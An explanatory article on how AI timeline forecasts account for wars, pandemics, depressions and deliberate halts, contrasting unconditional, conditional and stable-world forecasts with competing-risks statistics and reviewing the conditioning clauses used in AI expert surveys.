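# Eliciting AI timeline forecasts that count wars, pandemics and other disruptions

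## AI timeline forecasts and the events that could interrupt them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated level of ability, given as probabilities over possible dates. The level of most interest is usually transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, or to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some timelines include futures in which a major war, a pandemic or a deliberate halt interrupts AI development, while others assume that nothing of the sort happens. Forecasters often don't say which kind they have given, though it is the first thing a reader needs to know.

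A forecast's stated conditions may not make clear whether it accounts for events such as war. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In November 2026, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The condition excludes a deliberate slowdown but doesn't mention a war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. The forecast probably accounts for the possibility of war anyway, because the group labels such forecasts "all-things-considered", which its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed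 since AI 2027* defines as forecasts of what will happen in the world.

### Reading a timeline

A full timeline forecast is a cumulative curve showing, for each year, the probability that the AI in question has arrived by then, so it can only rise or stay level. A statement such as "60% by 2040" gives one point on the curve. The median is the date when the curve crosses 50%, and the mode is the most likely year of arrival.

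These summaries can differ widely. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord also uses a different threshold, which is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

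Interruptions matter most in the long right-hand tail of a curve showing the cumulative probability that AI has arrived by each date. An arrival date after 2050 may mean that AI proved hard to build or that a war delayed it by twenty years, and the curve looks the same in both cases. If some futures end in a collapse from which AI development never recovers, the curve should also level off below 100%.

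A disrupting event is one that would stop AI development or delay it by years, such as a great-power war, a severe pandemic, a depression, the loss of chip supply, or a deliberate halt. A forecaster can treat these events in three ways.

- An unconditional forecast is the probability that something happens, counting every future, including those with disrupting events.
- A conditional forecast is the probability that it happens among only those futures in which a stated condition holds, for instance that no nuclear war comes first.
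- A stable-world forecast is the probability that it would happen if one took disrupting events out of the forecaster's picture of the world.

In everyday speech, "assuming no catastrophe" can mean either of the last two. They can give different answers because the futures in which AI arrives before a war are disproportionately those in which it arrives early.

### Three kinds of disrupting event

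Some disruptive events, such as a natural pandemic or a nuclear war that grows out of an unrelated border dispute, have nothing to do with AI. Their probability is the same whether AI research is advancing quickly or stalled, so adjusting a forecast for them is simple. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% probability of transformative AI by 2040 in a stable world, and a 10% chance of a pandemic soon enough and bad enough to prevent that. The unconditional forecast is 60% times the 90% chance of avoiding such a pandemic, or 54%.

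The longer the wait for transformative AI, the more likely one of these events is to happen first. Forecasters express this risk as a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 2% a year adds up to about 4% over two years and about 22% over twelve. Someone with Ord's median of 2038 therefore has to account for a risk that someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 can almost ignore.

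AI progress makes other events more or less likely. Governments may fight over chips or regulate AI heavily because they see it becoming powerful. Better biological tools could help someone engineer a pandemic, but might also help doctors contain a natural one. An AI system short of the transformative level could cause a catastrophe that ends further development. (If transformative AI causes the catastrophe, the forecast event has already happened.) AI progress also affects the chance of a deliberate halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay calling for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Its proponents want the deal because they think superintelligence is close, so they would have little reason to press for it if AI had stalled.

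Because of that link, multiplying the 60% by the overall chance of no war gives the wrong answer. Suppose, as before, that AI has a 60% chance of being on course to arrive by 2040, and that the chance of a war over chips early enough to stop it is 20% in those futures and 5% in the others. The overall chance of war is then 14%, and multiplying 60% by the 86% chance of no war gives about 52%. The right answer is 60% times 80%, or 48%, because war is more likely in the futures where AI is on course. If war were more likely in the other futures, the shortcut would give too low a figure.

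A third group of events acts slowly. In a depression, or a long fall in investment after a bubble bursts, laboratories buy fewer chips and hire fewer people, so progress slows. These events often don't happen on a particular day, which makes a yes-or-no probability a poor fit. Asking how much slower progress would be, and for how long, works better. These events are also the most likely to be included in a forecast already, because any model that projects spending on computing power depends on assumptions about investment, and the range of those assumptions may include a slump.

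The same event can belong to different groups depending on its cause. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, argues that most AI forecasts that mention a Chinese attack on Taiwan treat it as a fight about AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to the American lead in computing power. The post argues that China's leaders also have older reasons to attack, including a military build-up with 2027 as a possible readiness date and worsening economic and population prospects, so war could come before either government takes advanced AI seriously. When the post appeared, traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and about 37% before 2030. The post's author thought the first figure was a little high.

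The argument's author concedes that readers should give it less weight if they are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030. The post was a response to forecasters moving their dates into the 2030s. Lifland and colleagues have since returned theirs to 2027, which leaves much less time for an unrelated war to come first, but the argument still holds for anyone whose median is closer to Ord's.

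### Stopping AI development and delaying it

An extinction-level war would end AI development, while a depression would delay it. A forecaster who gives a single probability for "disruption" can easily obscure this difference, which can matter more than the probability itself.

The same forecaster might have a stable-world curve that reaches 50% in 2037 and 60% in 2040, and see a 30% chance of a disruptive event unrelated to AI in the next few years. If the event would stop development permanently, the unconditional forecast for 2040 is 70% of 60%, or 42%, which is 18 percentage points below the stable-world forecast. If the event had the same 30% chance but would only delay development by three years, the disrupted futures would reach 50% in 2040, the stable-world figure for 2037. The unconditional forecast would then be 70% of 60% plus 30% of 50%, or 57%, which is 3 points below the stable-world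 forecast.

Whether a delay amounts to a stop also depends on the forecast's deadline. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of what would happen if Taiwan's chip factories were lost. In one, other firms take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. In the other, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. After a war in 2028, the shorter delay would barely affect a forecast for 2050 but could invalidate one for 2029. The longer delay would rule out most arrivals before the early 2040s. A commenter on the post expects a milder slowdown than older reports did, since TSMC now has a working factory in Arizona. Because the estimates differ so much, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of war also needs to estimate how long the delay would last.

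Statisticians call events "competing risks" when whichever comes first can prevent the others. The standard examples are medical. A patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer, so a researcher who ignores heart attacks will misjudge how many patients the cancer kills. Transformative AI and an extinction-level war are competing risks in this sense, but a three-year depression does not compete with transformative AI because AI can still arrive afterwards.

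### Who needs which forecast

Researchers who compare models of AI progress want the stable-world forecast, which assumes no major disruptions, because it helps them see whether forecasters disagree about AI itself. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching an AI milestone by 2040 and another gives 48%. They may disagree about how fast algorithms improve, or they may agree on everything about AI and disagree about the chance of a war over Taiwan. Evidence from the next generation of AI systems could settle the first disagreement but would do little to settle the second.

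Someone planning a budget, a law or a career needs the unconditional forecast, because wars, pandemics and other disruptions could happen while the plan is being carried out. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which needs about five years to be planned, published and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about 1 in 5, and so estimates that a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The reason AI is late doesn't affect this calculation. A stable-world forecast would normally be higher than 1 in 5, so someone who used it would give up on the book too readily.

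An unconditional forecast is more useful to planners, though, when the forecaster also lists the main events that could disrupt AI development, with a probability and a likely delay for each. A foundation that expects AI to arrive late because the research is hard would prepare differently from one that expects a war to delay it. Ord points out that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and the public may want very different rules for AI.

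A government deciding whether to halt AI development needs a forecast that assumes it will do nothing but still counts the chance of war and pandemic. If the forecast also counted the chance of the government's own halt, the government might conclude that AI is far off and a halt unnecessary. This is a good reason for the condition that Lifland and colleagues attach to their 2027 forecast, since they go on to urge an industry-wide pause and an international agreement.

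### Leaving disruptions out and counting them twice

Forecasters may leave out disruptive events without saying so, and readers then mistake a forecast that assumes a stable world for an unconditional one. Leaving these events out can be sensible. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls it "perfectly reasonable" to build a model without outside shocks, provided the forecaster says so and estimates the probability of those shocks where it is significant. The problem is worse in a group, because if some members count wars and others do not, their average mixes two quantities in unknown proportions.

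Writers of detailed scenarios are tempted to leave out disruptions because each one is unlikely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario probably should have had more "crazy things happening" in it, but that critics would have seized on any particular one as very unlikely. They would have been right that each event was unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens can be much higher. For twenty independent events with a 2% chance each, it is about 33%.

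The opposite mistake is to count the same risk twice. Suppose a forecaster lowers an estimate from 60% to 48% to account for a 20% risk of war, and reports 48%. An analyst who thinks this figure assumes no disruptions multiplies it by 80% again and publishes 38%. Treating overlapping risks as unrelated can also lower a forecast too much. Brookings (2026) warns that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan could cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars, with a risk of nuclear escalation. Such a war would probably also cut off the chip supply, so a great-power war, a chip shortage and a depression could all happen together. Three risks of 10% each reduce a forecast by about 27% if they are unrelated, but by only 10% if they always occur together.

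Two questioning techniques are relevant to these errors. Decomposition splits a forecast into parts, such as AI progress in a stable world and the chance of war, which the forecaster estimates separately and then combines by the rules of probability. Unpacking means naming the particular ways an event could happen when asking for its probability, such as asking about "a war, a pandemic, a depression or anything else" instead of "a disruption". Both bring neglected events to mind, but they can also lead a forecaster to lower an estimate for the risk of war when the original number already included it.

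Researchers judge whether such techniques help by looking at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Skill at forecasting one part of a decomposition doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, largely on geopolitical questions, so they may seem well suited to forecasting wars. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

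Any such record depends on resolution, meaning a later ruling on whether the answer to a question was yes or no. A tournament organiser can then apply a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to score best by reporting what they believe. This works well for an unconditional forecast of AI by 2040, as long as someone survives to make the ruling. It works poorly for a stable-world forecast because, after a war, nobody can observe when AI would have arrived without the war.

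## What "assuming no catastrophe" means in probability theory

People who ask for an AI timeline often add a condition such as "assuming no catastrophe". Scott Garrabrant argued in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, a 2018 post on the online forum LessWrong, that hardly anyone wants the number this condition produces. The post discusses the question of when someone thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, is 50% likely, "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first".

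Garrabrant suspected that most people who hear this question imagine a world where collapse is impossible and give a forecast for that world, called a stable-world forecast. The answer to the question as worded is a conditional forecast, which differs from a stable-world forecast even for someone whose beliefs are consistent.

### Alice's four answers

The post's example is an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who thinks that, without a nuclear war, AGI would arrive in the next 100 years, with every year equally likely. She also thinks that, without AGI, an extinction-level nuclear war would happen in the next 100 years, again with every year equally likely. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other. Alice isn't worried about any other catastrophe.

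Suppose we draw 1,000 futures from Alice's beliefs, each with a date for AGI and a date for war, and look at them in year 50.

- In 250 futures both dates fall in the first 50 years. AGI comes first in 125 of them and war in the other 125.
- In 250 futures only the AGI date falls in the first 50 years, so AGI arrives.
- In 250 futures only the war date does, so war happens.
- In 250 futures nothing has happened yet. AGI will eventually come first in half of these.

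By year 50, AGI has arrived in 375 futures and war has happened in 375. The unconditional probability of AGI by year 50 is 37.5%. If war were removed, AGI would also arrive by year 50 in the 125 futures where war had come first and prevented it, which would raise the probability to 50%. The 375 futures with AGI by year 50 are 75% of the 500 in which AGI comes before war at any time, and 60% of the 625 with no war by year 50.

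The same reasoning gives the date at which each probability reaches 50%. Let x be the fraction of the century that has passed. AGI can arrive at a given moment u only if war has not happened by then, which has probability 1 − u. Integrating this from 0 to x gives x − x²/2, the unconditional probability that AGI has arrived by x. This reaches 50% only at the end of the century, when x is 1, because half of Alice's futures never get AGI.

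AGI comes first in half of all futures, so the probability among those futures is twice the unconditional probability, or 2x − x². This reaches one half when x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 years. Conditioning instead on no war by the date in question means dividing the unconditional probability by the chance of no war so far, 1 − x + x²/2. The result reaches one half when x = 1 − 1/√3, or about 42 years.

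| Meaning of the question | AGI is 50% likely by | Chance of AGI by year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| War removed from Alice's picture of the world | year 50 | 50% |
| Only futures in which AGI comes before war | year 29 | 75% |
| Only futures with no war by the date in question | year 42 | 60% |
| Every future | year 100 | 37.5% |

Garrabrant gives 33 years as Alice's median among futures in which AGI comes first, but 33 is the mean and the median is 29. The correction slightly strengthens the argument because it widens the gap from the 50 years Alice would give if she ignored war.

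### Why the condition makes AGI look closer

Assuming no war before AGI shifts the forecast toward earlier dates, because a later AGI date leaves more years in which war could come first. The shift doesn't require AI research to go any faster. If AGI is due in year 10, there is a 90% chance that no war comes first, and if it is due in year 90, the chance is 10%. Alice thinks the two dates are equally likely, but among the futures in which AGI comes before war, year 10 is nine times as common as year 90.

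Because of this selection effect, Alice's forecast for AGI can get shorter just because she becomes more worried about war. If she came to think that war would happen within 50 years instead of 100, again with every year equally likely, her median time to AGI, given that AGI comes before war, would fall from 29 years to about 15. A reader who took the figure as a statement about AI would wrongly conclude that she had become much more impressed by recent progress.

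The effect is weaker for "no war by that date" because this condition includes the futures in which neither event has happened yet. Both readings are natural, and "assuming no catastrophe" alone could mean either.

One commenter on the post thought that most people consider AGI and nuclear war separately, so they leave war out of an AGI forecast even if nobody tells them to. More careful respondents adjust for war, so a survey collects a mixture of answers. Another commenter suspected that people already answer the stable-world question and that better wording would change few survey results, but still favoured better wording. Neither the commenters nor Garrabrant had data on how people read the question.

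### Replacing the futures that end in war

Garrabrant wanted a procedure that would get from Alice's actual beliefs, in which war is possible, to the 50-year answer. It goes as follows.

1. Draw a future at random. If AGI comes first, keep it.
2. If the future ends in war in year t, replace it with a random future in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe happens before year t.
3. If the replacement also ends in war, repeat the step from the date of the new war, and go on until AGI comes first.

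Of the 1,000 futures above, 375 reach AGI by year 50 with no replacement, and 375 end in war by then. If a war comes in year 20, the replacement future has neither war nor AGI in its first 20 years. Once any further wars have been replaced too, AGI is equally likely in each of the remaining 80 years, so the probability of AGI by year 50 is 30/80, or 37.5%. For a war in year 45, the probability is 5/55, or about 9%. Averaged over all the wars before year 50, a third of the replacements reach AGI by year 50. That adds 125 futures to the original 375, and the total of 500 matches the 50% that Alice would give if war did not exist.

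Ordinary conditioning uses the same steps without the requirement about the years before t. If a future has a war in year 45, the procedure replaces that future with a new one that starts from the present and may have AGI in year 5. The selection effect is the extra early arrivals that these replacements add.

Medical statisticians have used nearly the same method since the 1960s. Some patients leave a study before the event of interest, so nobody knows when it would have happened to them. The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate from such incomplete records how the probability of the event builds up over time. *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (Tichy, 2025) describes a way of computing it that Bradley Efron introduced in 1967. When a patient drops out at a certain age, Efron's method divides that patient's probability equally among those still under observation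 beyond that age. In Alice's case, war takes the place of dropping out.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a shorter method, weighting each future by the inverse of the probability of war before its AGI date. This is close to an alternative form of the Kaplan–Meier estimator that Tichy mentions, but the correct weight is the inverse of the probability of *no* war before that date. A future with AGI in year 80 had a 20% chance of avoiding war until then, so it counts five times. A future with AGI in year 10 had a 90% chance, so it counts about 1.1 times. These weights cancel the selection effect exactly, and the median is again 50 years.

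### The general formulas

Alice's flat probabilities make the arithmetic easy, but the same calculation works for any pair of competing risks. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) gives the standard version, which starts from the hazard rate of each event in futures where neither has happened yet. The unconditional probability of AI by some date is found by multiplying the AI hazard at each moment by the chance that neither event has happened so far, then adding up the results. If the risks are independent, the stable-world probability uses the same AI hazard but multiplies it by the chance that AI has not arrived, ignoring disruptions. That chance is at least as large, so the stable-world probability is never below the unconditional one.

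The formulas are simpler when both hazards are constant. Let a be the hazard of AI, d the hazard of a disruption that permanently ends AI development, and T the number of years until the deadline. We write exp(x) for e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

- Stable-world probability by T: 1 − exp(−aT)
- Unconditional probability by T: a/(a + d) × (1 − exp(−(a + d)T))

In the unconditional formula, the part in brackets is the chance that either event has happened by T, and a/(a + d) is the chance that the event was AI.

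Two forecasters might both put the risk of a permanent disruption at 2% a year but differ on AI. If one has an AI hazard of 10% a year and forecasts the next 10 years, and the other has an AI hazard of 2% a year and forecasts the next 50, they will give the same stable-world probability that AI arrives within the period.

| Probability of AI by the deadline | AI hazard 10%, 10 years | AI hazard 2%, 50 years |
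|---|---|---|
| Disruptions removed | 63% | 63% |
| Only futures in which AI comes before a disruption | 70% | 86% |
| Only futures with no disruption by the deadline | 66% | 76% |
| Every future | 58% | 43% |

Disruptions lower the short forecast by 5 percentage points and the long one by 20. The yearly risk is the same, but the long forecast leaves more time for a disruption to happen before AI arrives. In a stable world, when AI arrives before the deadline, it takes about 4 years on average in the short forecast and about 21 in the long one, which is about five times as long.

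The two conditional figures instead rise above the stable-world figure as the horizon gets longer. Reading "given that AI comes first" as "in a stable world" therefore causes an error of 7 points in the short forecast and 23 points in the long one.

With the same 2% risk and a constant AI hazard, the unconditional probability of AI arriving by the stable-world median date is 49% if that date is two years away and 45% if it is twelve years away. For the forecaster with the 2% AI hazard, the unconditional probability never rises above 50%, because a disruption is as likely as AI to come first.

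### Two mistakes that the formulas expose

A common shortcut is to multiply the stable-world probability by the chance that no disruption happens before the deadline. For the two forecasters above, this gives 52% instead of 58%, and 23% instead of 43%. These results are too low because the shortcut counts disruptions that happen after AI has already arrived, such as a war in year 40 when AI arrived in year 15. Multiplication works only if the risk is defined as a disruption early enough to stop AI from arriving, so the order of events matters in any forecast that multiplies several risks together.

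The opposite mistake is to report stable-world probabilities as if they described the actual world. Putter and colleagues illustrate this with data on 329 men with HIV in Amsterdam. They looked at which came first, a diagnosis of AIDS or the appearance of a more aggressive form of the virus. When they estimated each probability by treating the other event as if the patient had left the study, they got 57% for AIDS and 50% for the aggressive virus within 13 years. Only one of the two can come first, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. The correct figures were 41% and 38%.

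The same check works on forecasts. The forecaster who gives both AI and disruption a hazard of 2% a year has a stable-world probability of 63% for AI within 50 years. The probability of a disruption, ignoring AI, is also 63%. If someone reports these as the probabilities that each happens first, the total is 126%. The unconditional probability of each happening first within 50 years is 43%, which leaves a 14% chance that neither happens.

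### Disruptions that only delay AI

The discussion so far has assumed that every disruption ends AI development permanently. If AI can still arrive after a disruption, the competing-risks formula underestimates the probability that AI arrives at all, because it includes only the cases where AI arrives before a disruption.

Statisticians handle this with multi-state models, which also track what happens after the first event. Putter and colleagues give the example of leukaemia. A relapse doesn't prevent a patient's death, but it changes the risk of death, so the model has one hazard for patients who have relapsed and another for those who haven't. A model of AI development could have an undisturbed state and a disrupted state, with a separate AI hazard in each. After a depression, the hazard might fall by half. After the loss of most chip production, it might fall to nearly zero and then recover.

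A simple version has at most one disruption, which stops AI development for L years and then lets it resume at the old rate. If the disruption comes in year s, T − L − s years of development remain before the deadline. The probability that AI arrives in those years is 1 − exp(−a(T − L − s)), or zero if no years are left. The unconditional probability is the average of this over the possible dates of the disruption, plus the probability that AI arrives before any disruption.

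| Effect of the disruption | AI hazard 10%, 10 years | AI hazard 2%, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (stable world) | 63% | 63% |
| Five-year delay | 60% | 61% |
| Twenty-year delay | 58% | 53% |
| Permanent end | 58% | 43% |

With a five-year delay, the gap is no longer larger for the longer horizon. The longer period includes more disruptions, but most of them end well before the deadline. A twenty-year delay lowers a ten-year forecast as much as extinction would, since AI can't arrive in time either way, but it lowers the fifty-year forecast only half as much. The gap therefore grows with the horizon when disruptions are permanent or cause delays that are long compared with the horizon. It may not grow for a recession or a short interruption in the supply of chips.

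### Where a catastrophe begins

A condition such as "no catastrophe" also needs a threshold for which setbacks count. A commenter on Garrabrant's post showed how such a threshold can badly distort a forecast, using the example of the first human landing on another planet. They supposed that the landing would take 50 years if all went well, but that a disaster might delay it. As the imagined disaster gets worse, the expected date moves later, as it should. But once the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes every future that contains it, and the expected date jumps earlier.

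The simple delay model shows the size of the jump. For the forecaster with hazards of 2% a year for both AI and a disruption, the median date for AI is 37 years away if disruptions cause a five-year delay, 40 years with a ten-year delay, and 46 years with a twenty-year delay. If "catastrophe" means anything that delays AI by more than twenty years, a disruption with a slightly longer delay counts as one, and the median given that no catastrophe comes first drops to 17 years.

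Removing catastrophes from the forecaster's model, as Garrabrant prefers, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The median then drops from 46 years to 35, because disasters just below the threshold count in full while those just above it are excluded. The commenter noted that with a realistic range of disasters, the date would turn downward gradually instead of dropping suddenly. Even so, two people with the same beliefs could give different dates if only one of them counts a fifteen-year chip shortage as a catastrophe. Question writers can avoid this by stating the threshold in years of delay.

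### When AI and war have common causes

Alice's two dates are independent, but one commenter on the post didn't think independence could be assumed for real catastrophes. The commenter described a chain in which climate change contributes to drought and civil war, great powers join the fighting, and the risk of nuclear war rises. Military conflict also drives computing. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated artillery firing tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons. If conflict makes both AGI and nuclear war more likely, their dates aren't independent.

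Another commenter confirmed that Garrabrant's procedure gives 50 years for Alice, but doubted that it measures anything clear when the two events depend on the same things, such as the pace of technology or political developments. They thought it would be simpler to ask Alice what she would predict about AGI if other considerations were removed from her model.

An example shows that the doubt is justified and that the simpler question also has difficulties. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be tense or calm. If it is tense, governments are racing each other to build AI, and AI and war each have a hazard of 10% a year. If it is calm, AI has a hazard of 2% a year and there is no risk of war. "The probability of AI within ten years, assuming no war" then has at least three reasonable values.

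- If war is impossible but the race goes on, the probability is 63% in the tense situation and 18% in the calm one, for an average of 41%.
- Garrabrant's procedure gives 36%. Every war happens in the tense situation, but if nothing has happened by year 5, there is a 71% chance that the situation is calm. The procedure therefore tends to replace a tense future with a calm one, where AI is slower.
- If the only way to rule out war is to end the rivalry behind it, every future is calm and the probability is 18%.

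The first and last of these values both describe what happens when war is removed, but they rest on different assumptions about what else must be removed with it. The right assumption depends on politics and cannot be determined mathematically.

### What the order of events can't reveal

An analyst can't avoid this problem by collecting only unconditional forecasts, because working out the stable-world figure from them requires an extra assumption. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved this.

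The proof concerns animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a "potential survival time" for each cause, the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and its cause. From many animals they can estimate the *crude* probabilities, the chance of surviving to a given age and then dying of a given cause while all the causes are present. They usually want the *net* probabilities, the chance of surviving to a given age if only one cause existed. In forecasting, the crude probabilities correspond to unconditional forecasts and the net probabilities to stable-world forecasts.

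Tsiatis showed that any set of crude probabilities, even one produced by strongly linked causes, can be reproduced exactly by a set of independent causes. A good fit between the data and a model with independent causes is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent, however many observations there are.

The errors can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 37% chance of surviving to age 10 (in arbitrary units). A researcher who had perfect data on animals exposed to both causes, but assumed the causes were independent, would calculate 14%.

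An analyst also couldn't use unconditional forecasts to distinguish the forecaster with the tense and calm situations from one who believes that AI and war are unrelated. Counting every future, the first forecaster gives a 31% chance that AI comes first within ten years and a 22% chance that war does. The second could give the same two probabilities for every date if the hazards they assumed changed over time in just the right way. But the second forecaster's stable-world figure would be 36%, while the first's would be 41% if the race continued without war.

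Unconditional forecasts do set limits on the stable-world probability. At one extreme, none of the futures in which war came first would have had AI by the deadline even without the war, so the stable-world probability is also 31%. At the other extreme, all of them would have, and it is 31% plus 22%, which comes to about 52% because both figures are rounded. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Arthur Peterson with limits of this kind and apply them to a machine that can fail in two ways. The limits are closer together, and so more useful, when disruptions are unlikely. For the forecaster with an AI hazard of 10% a year and a ten-year deadline, the range is 58% to 70%. For the one with a 2% hazard and a fifty-year deadline, it is 43% to 86%.

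More detailed information can sometimes get around this result. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which data on explanatory variables, such as a patient's age or treatment, let researchers recover the net probabilities in two common types of model. A forecaster could provide something similar by giving separate forecasts for different levels of international tension. Putter and colleagues warn, though, that such data may only replace one untestable assumption with another, namely that the risks are independent among cases with the same values of those variables.

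The theorem limits what an analyst can calculate from someone's unconditional forecasts. The forecaster can still state a stable-world forecast directly, because a person, unlike a set of medical records, can describe how AI and war are linked. An analyst who wants both the unconditional and the stable-world forecast therefore has to ask for each.

### "Given that no war happens" and "if war were prevented"

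Shared causes also change what a forecaster learns from the absence of war. In the earlier example, a war over chips is more likely in futures where AI is on course. AI has a 60% chance of being on course to arrive by 2040, the unconditional probability that it arrives by then is 48%, and the overall chance of no such war is 86%. The probability of AI *given that no war happens* is 48% divided by 86%, or about 56%. It would be 60% *if war were prevented* and nothing else changed.

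The conditional figure is lower here because the absence of a war over chips by 2040 makes it slightly more likely that AI was not advanced enough to be worth fighting over. Preventing a war would change the outcome without providing evidence about how AI was progressing. The conditional forecast is less optimistic than the stable-world one here but was more optimistic in Alice's case, so a reader cannot correct for the difference by always adjusting in the same direction.

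Medical researchers make the same distinction. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a trial of oestrogen therapy for men with prostate cancer, some of whom died of heart disease. The risk of death from prostate cancer "without elimination" of other causes is the risk in the actual world. The risk "under elimination" is what it would be if researchers had somehow prevented deaths from other causes. Estimating the second risk from data requires three assumptions.

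- Given everything that the researchers have measured, a patient's death from heart disease must tell them nothing further about when the same patient would have died of cancer.
- In every group of patients that they compare, some must avoid the competing event.
- The intervention that removes the competing event must be well defined.

Young and colleagues consider the last assumption especially troublesome when nobody has specified how the other deaths would be prevented. It is at least as troublesome for "no war", because deterrence, a peace treaty or the collapse of one of the rivals could each prevent a war between the United States and China, with very different effects on AI.

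Putter and colleagues trace the study of competing risks to the eighteenth century, when Bernoulli studied how eradicating smallpox would affect death rates. Critics of such calculations have long objected that removing one cause of death can change the risk from the others. Putter and colleagues think that ignoring this may be reasonable for machine parts but rarely is for people.

Many statisticians would avoid hypothetical worlds altogether. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) says that imagining competing events away is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. *Analysis of multistate data with realistic rate models and multiple time scales* (Carstensen, 2018) gives analysts the rules "do not condition on the future" and "stick to this world". Only the unconditional forecast follows both rules, because a forecast conditional on AGI coming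 before war breaks the first and a stable-world forecast breaks the second.

That advice suits planners better than people comparing their views on AI. Garrabrant preferred the stable-world question because it helps people understand each other's models of AI and find where they disagree. For that purpose, they only need to imagine the same world, which they can do if the question describes it. For example, forecasters could be asked to assume that China and the United States settle their dispute over Taiwan but keep competing over chips and AI. A forecaster could answer 60% to that question, and 45% if the settlement also limits the size of AI training runs, without changing any belief about AI or war.

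## What surveys and published forecasts assume about the world

Researchers who survey AI experts have used only a few words, or none, to describe the world they want respondents to imagine.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites several early polls whose questions, as quoted there, had no such clause. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build computers as intelligent as an adult human. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". An answer of "never" could mean either that the person thought machines can't be that intelligent or that they expected civilisation to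 collapse first.

In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. They asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median answer for 50% was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom used a different clause in their 2012 and 2013 survey, asking people to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The 170 who replied gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and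 2075 for 90%.

### What the two clauses rule out

The 2011 and 2012 clauses exclude different events. A depression that halved research budgets would probably be a "major negative disruption", but few people would call it a global catastrophe that "halts progress". If Taiwan's chip factories were lost, AI developers might run short of hardware while most scientists worked as before, so a respondent could argue that scientific activity had continued. A deliberate halt is even harder to classify, because someone who thinks it would save lives may not consider it negative. Neither clause specifies how long a delay must be to count.

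The research group AI Impacts kept Müller and Bostrom's clause in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys but asked about much more capable AI. In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so their 50% date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

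| Survey | Assumption about the world | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Science continues without major negative disruption | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Same | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
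| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | Same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | None stated | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

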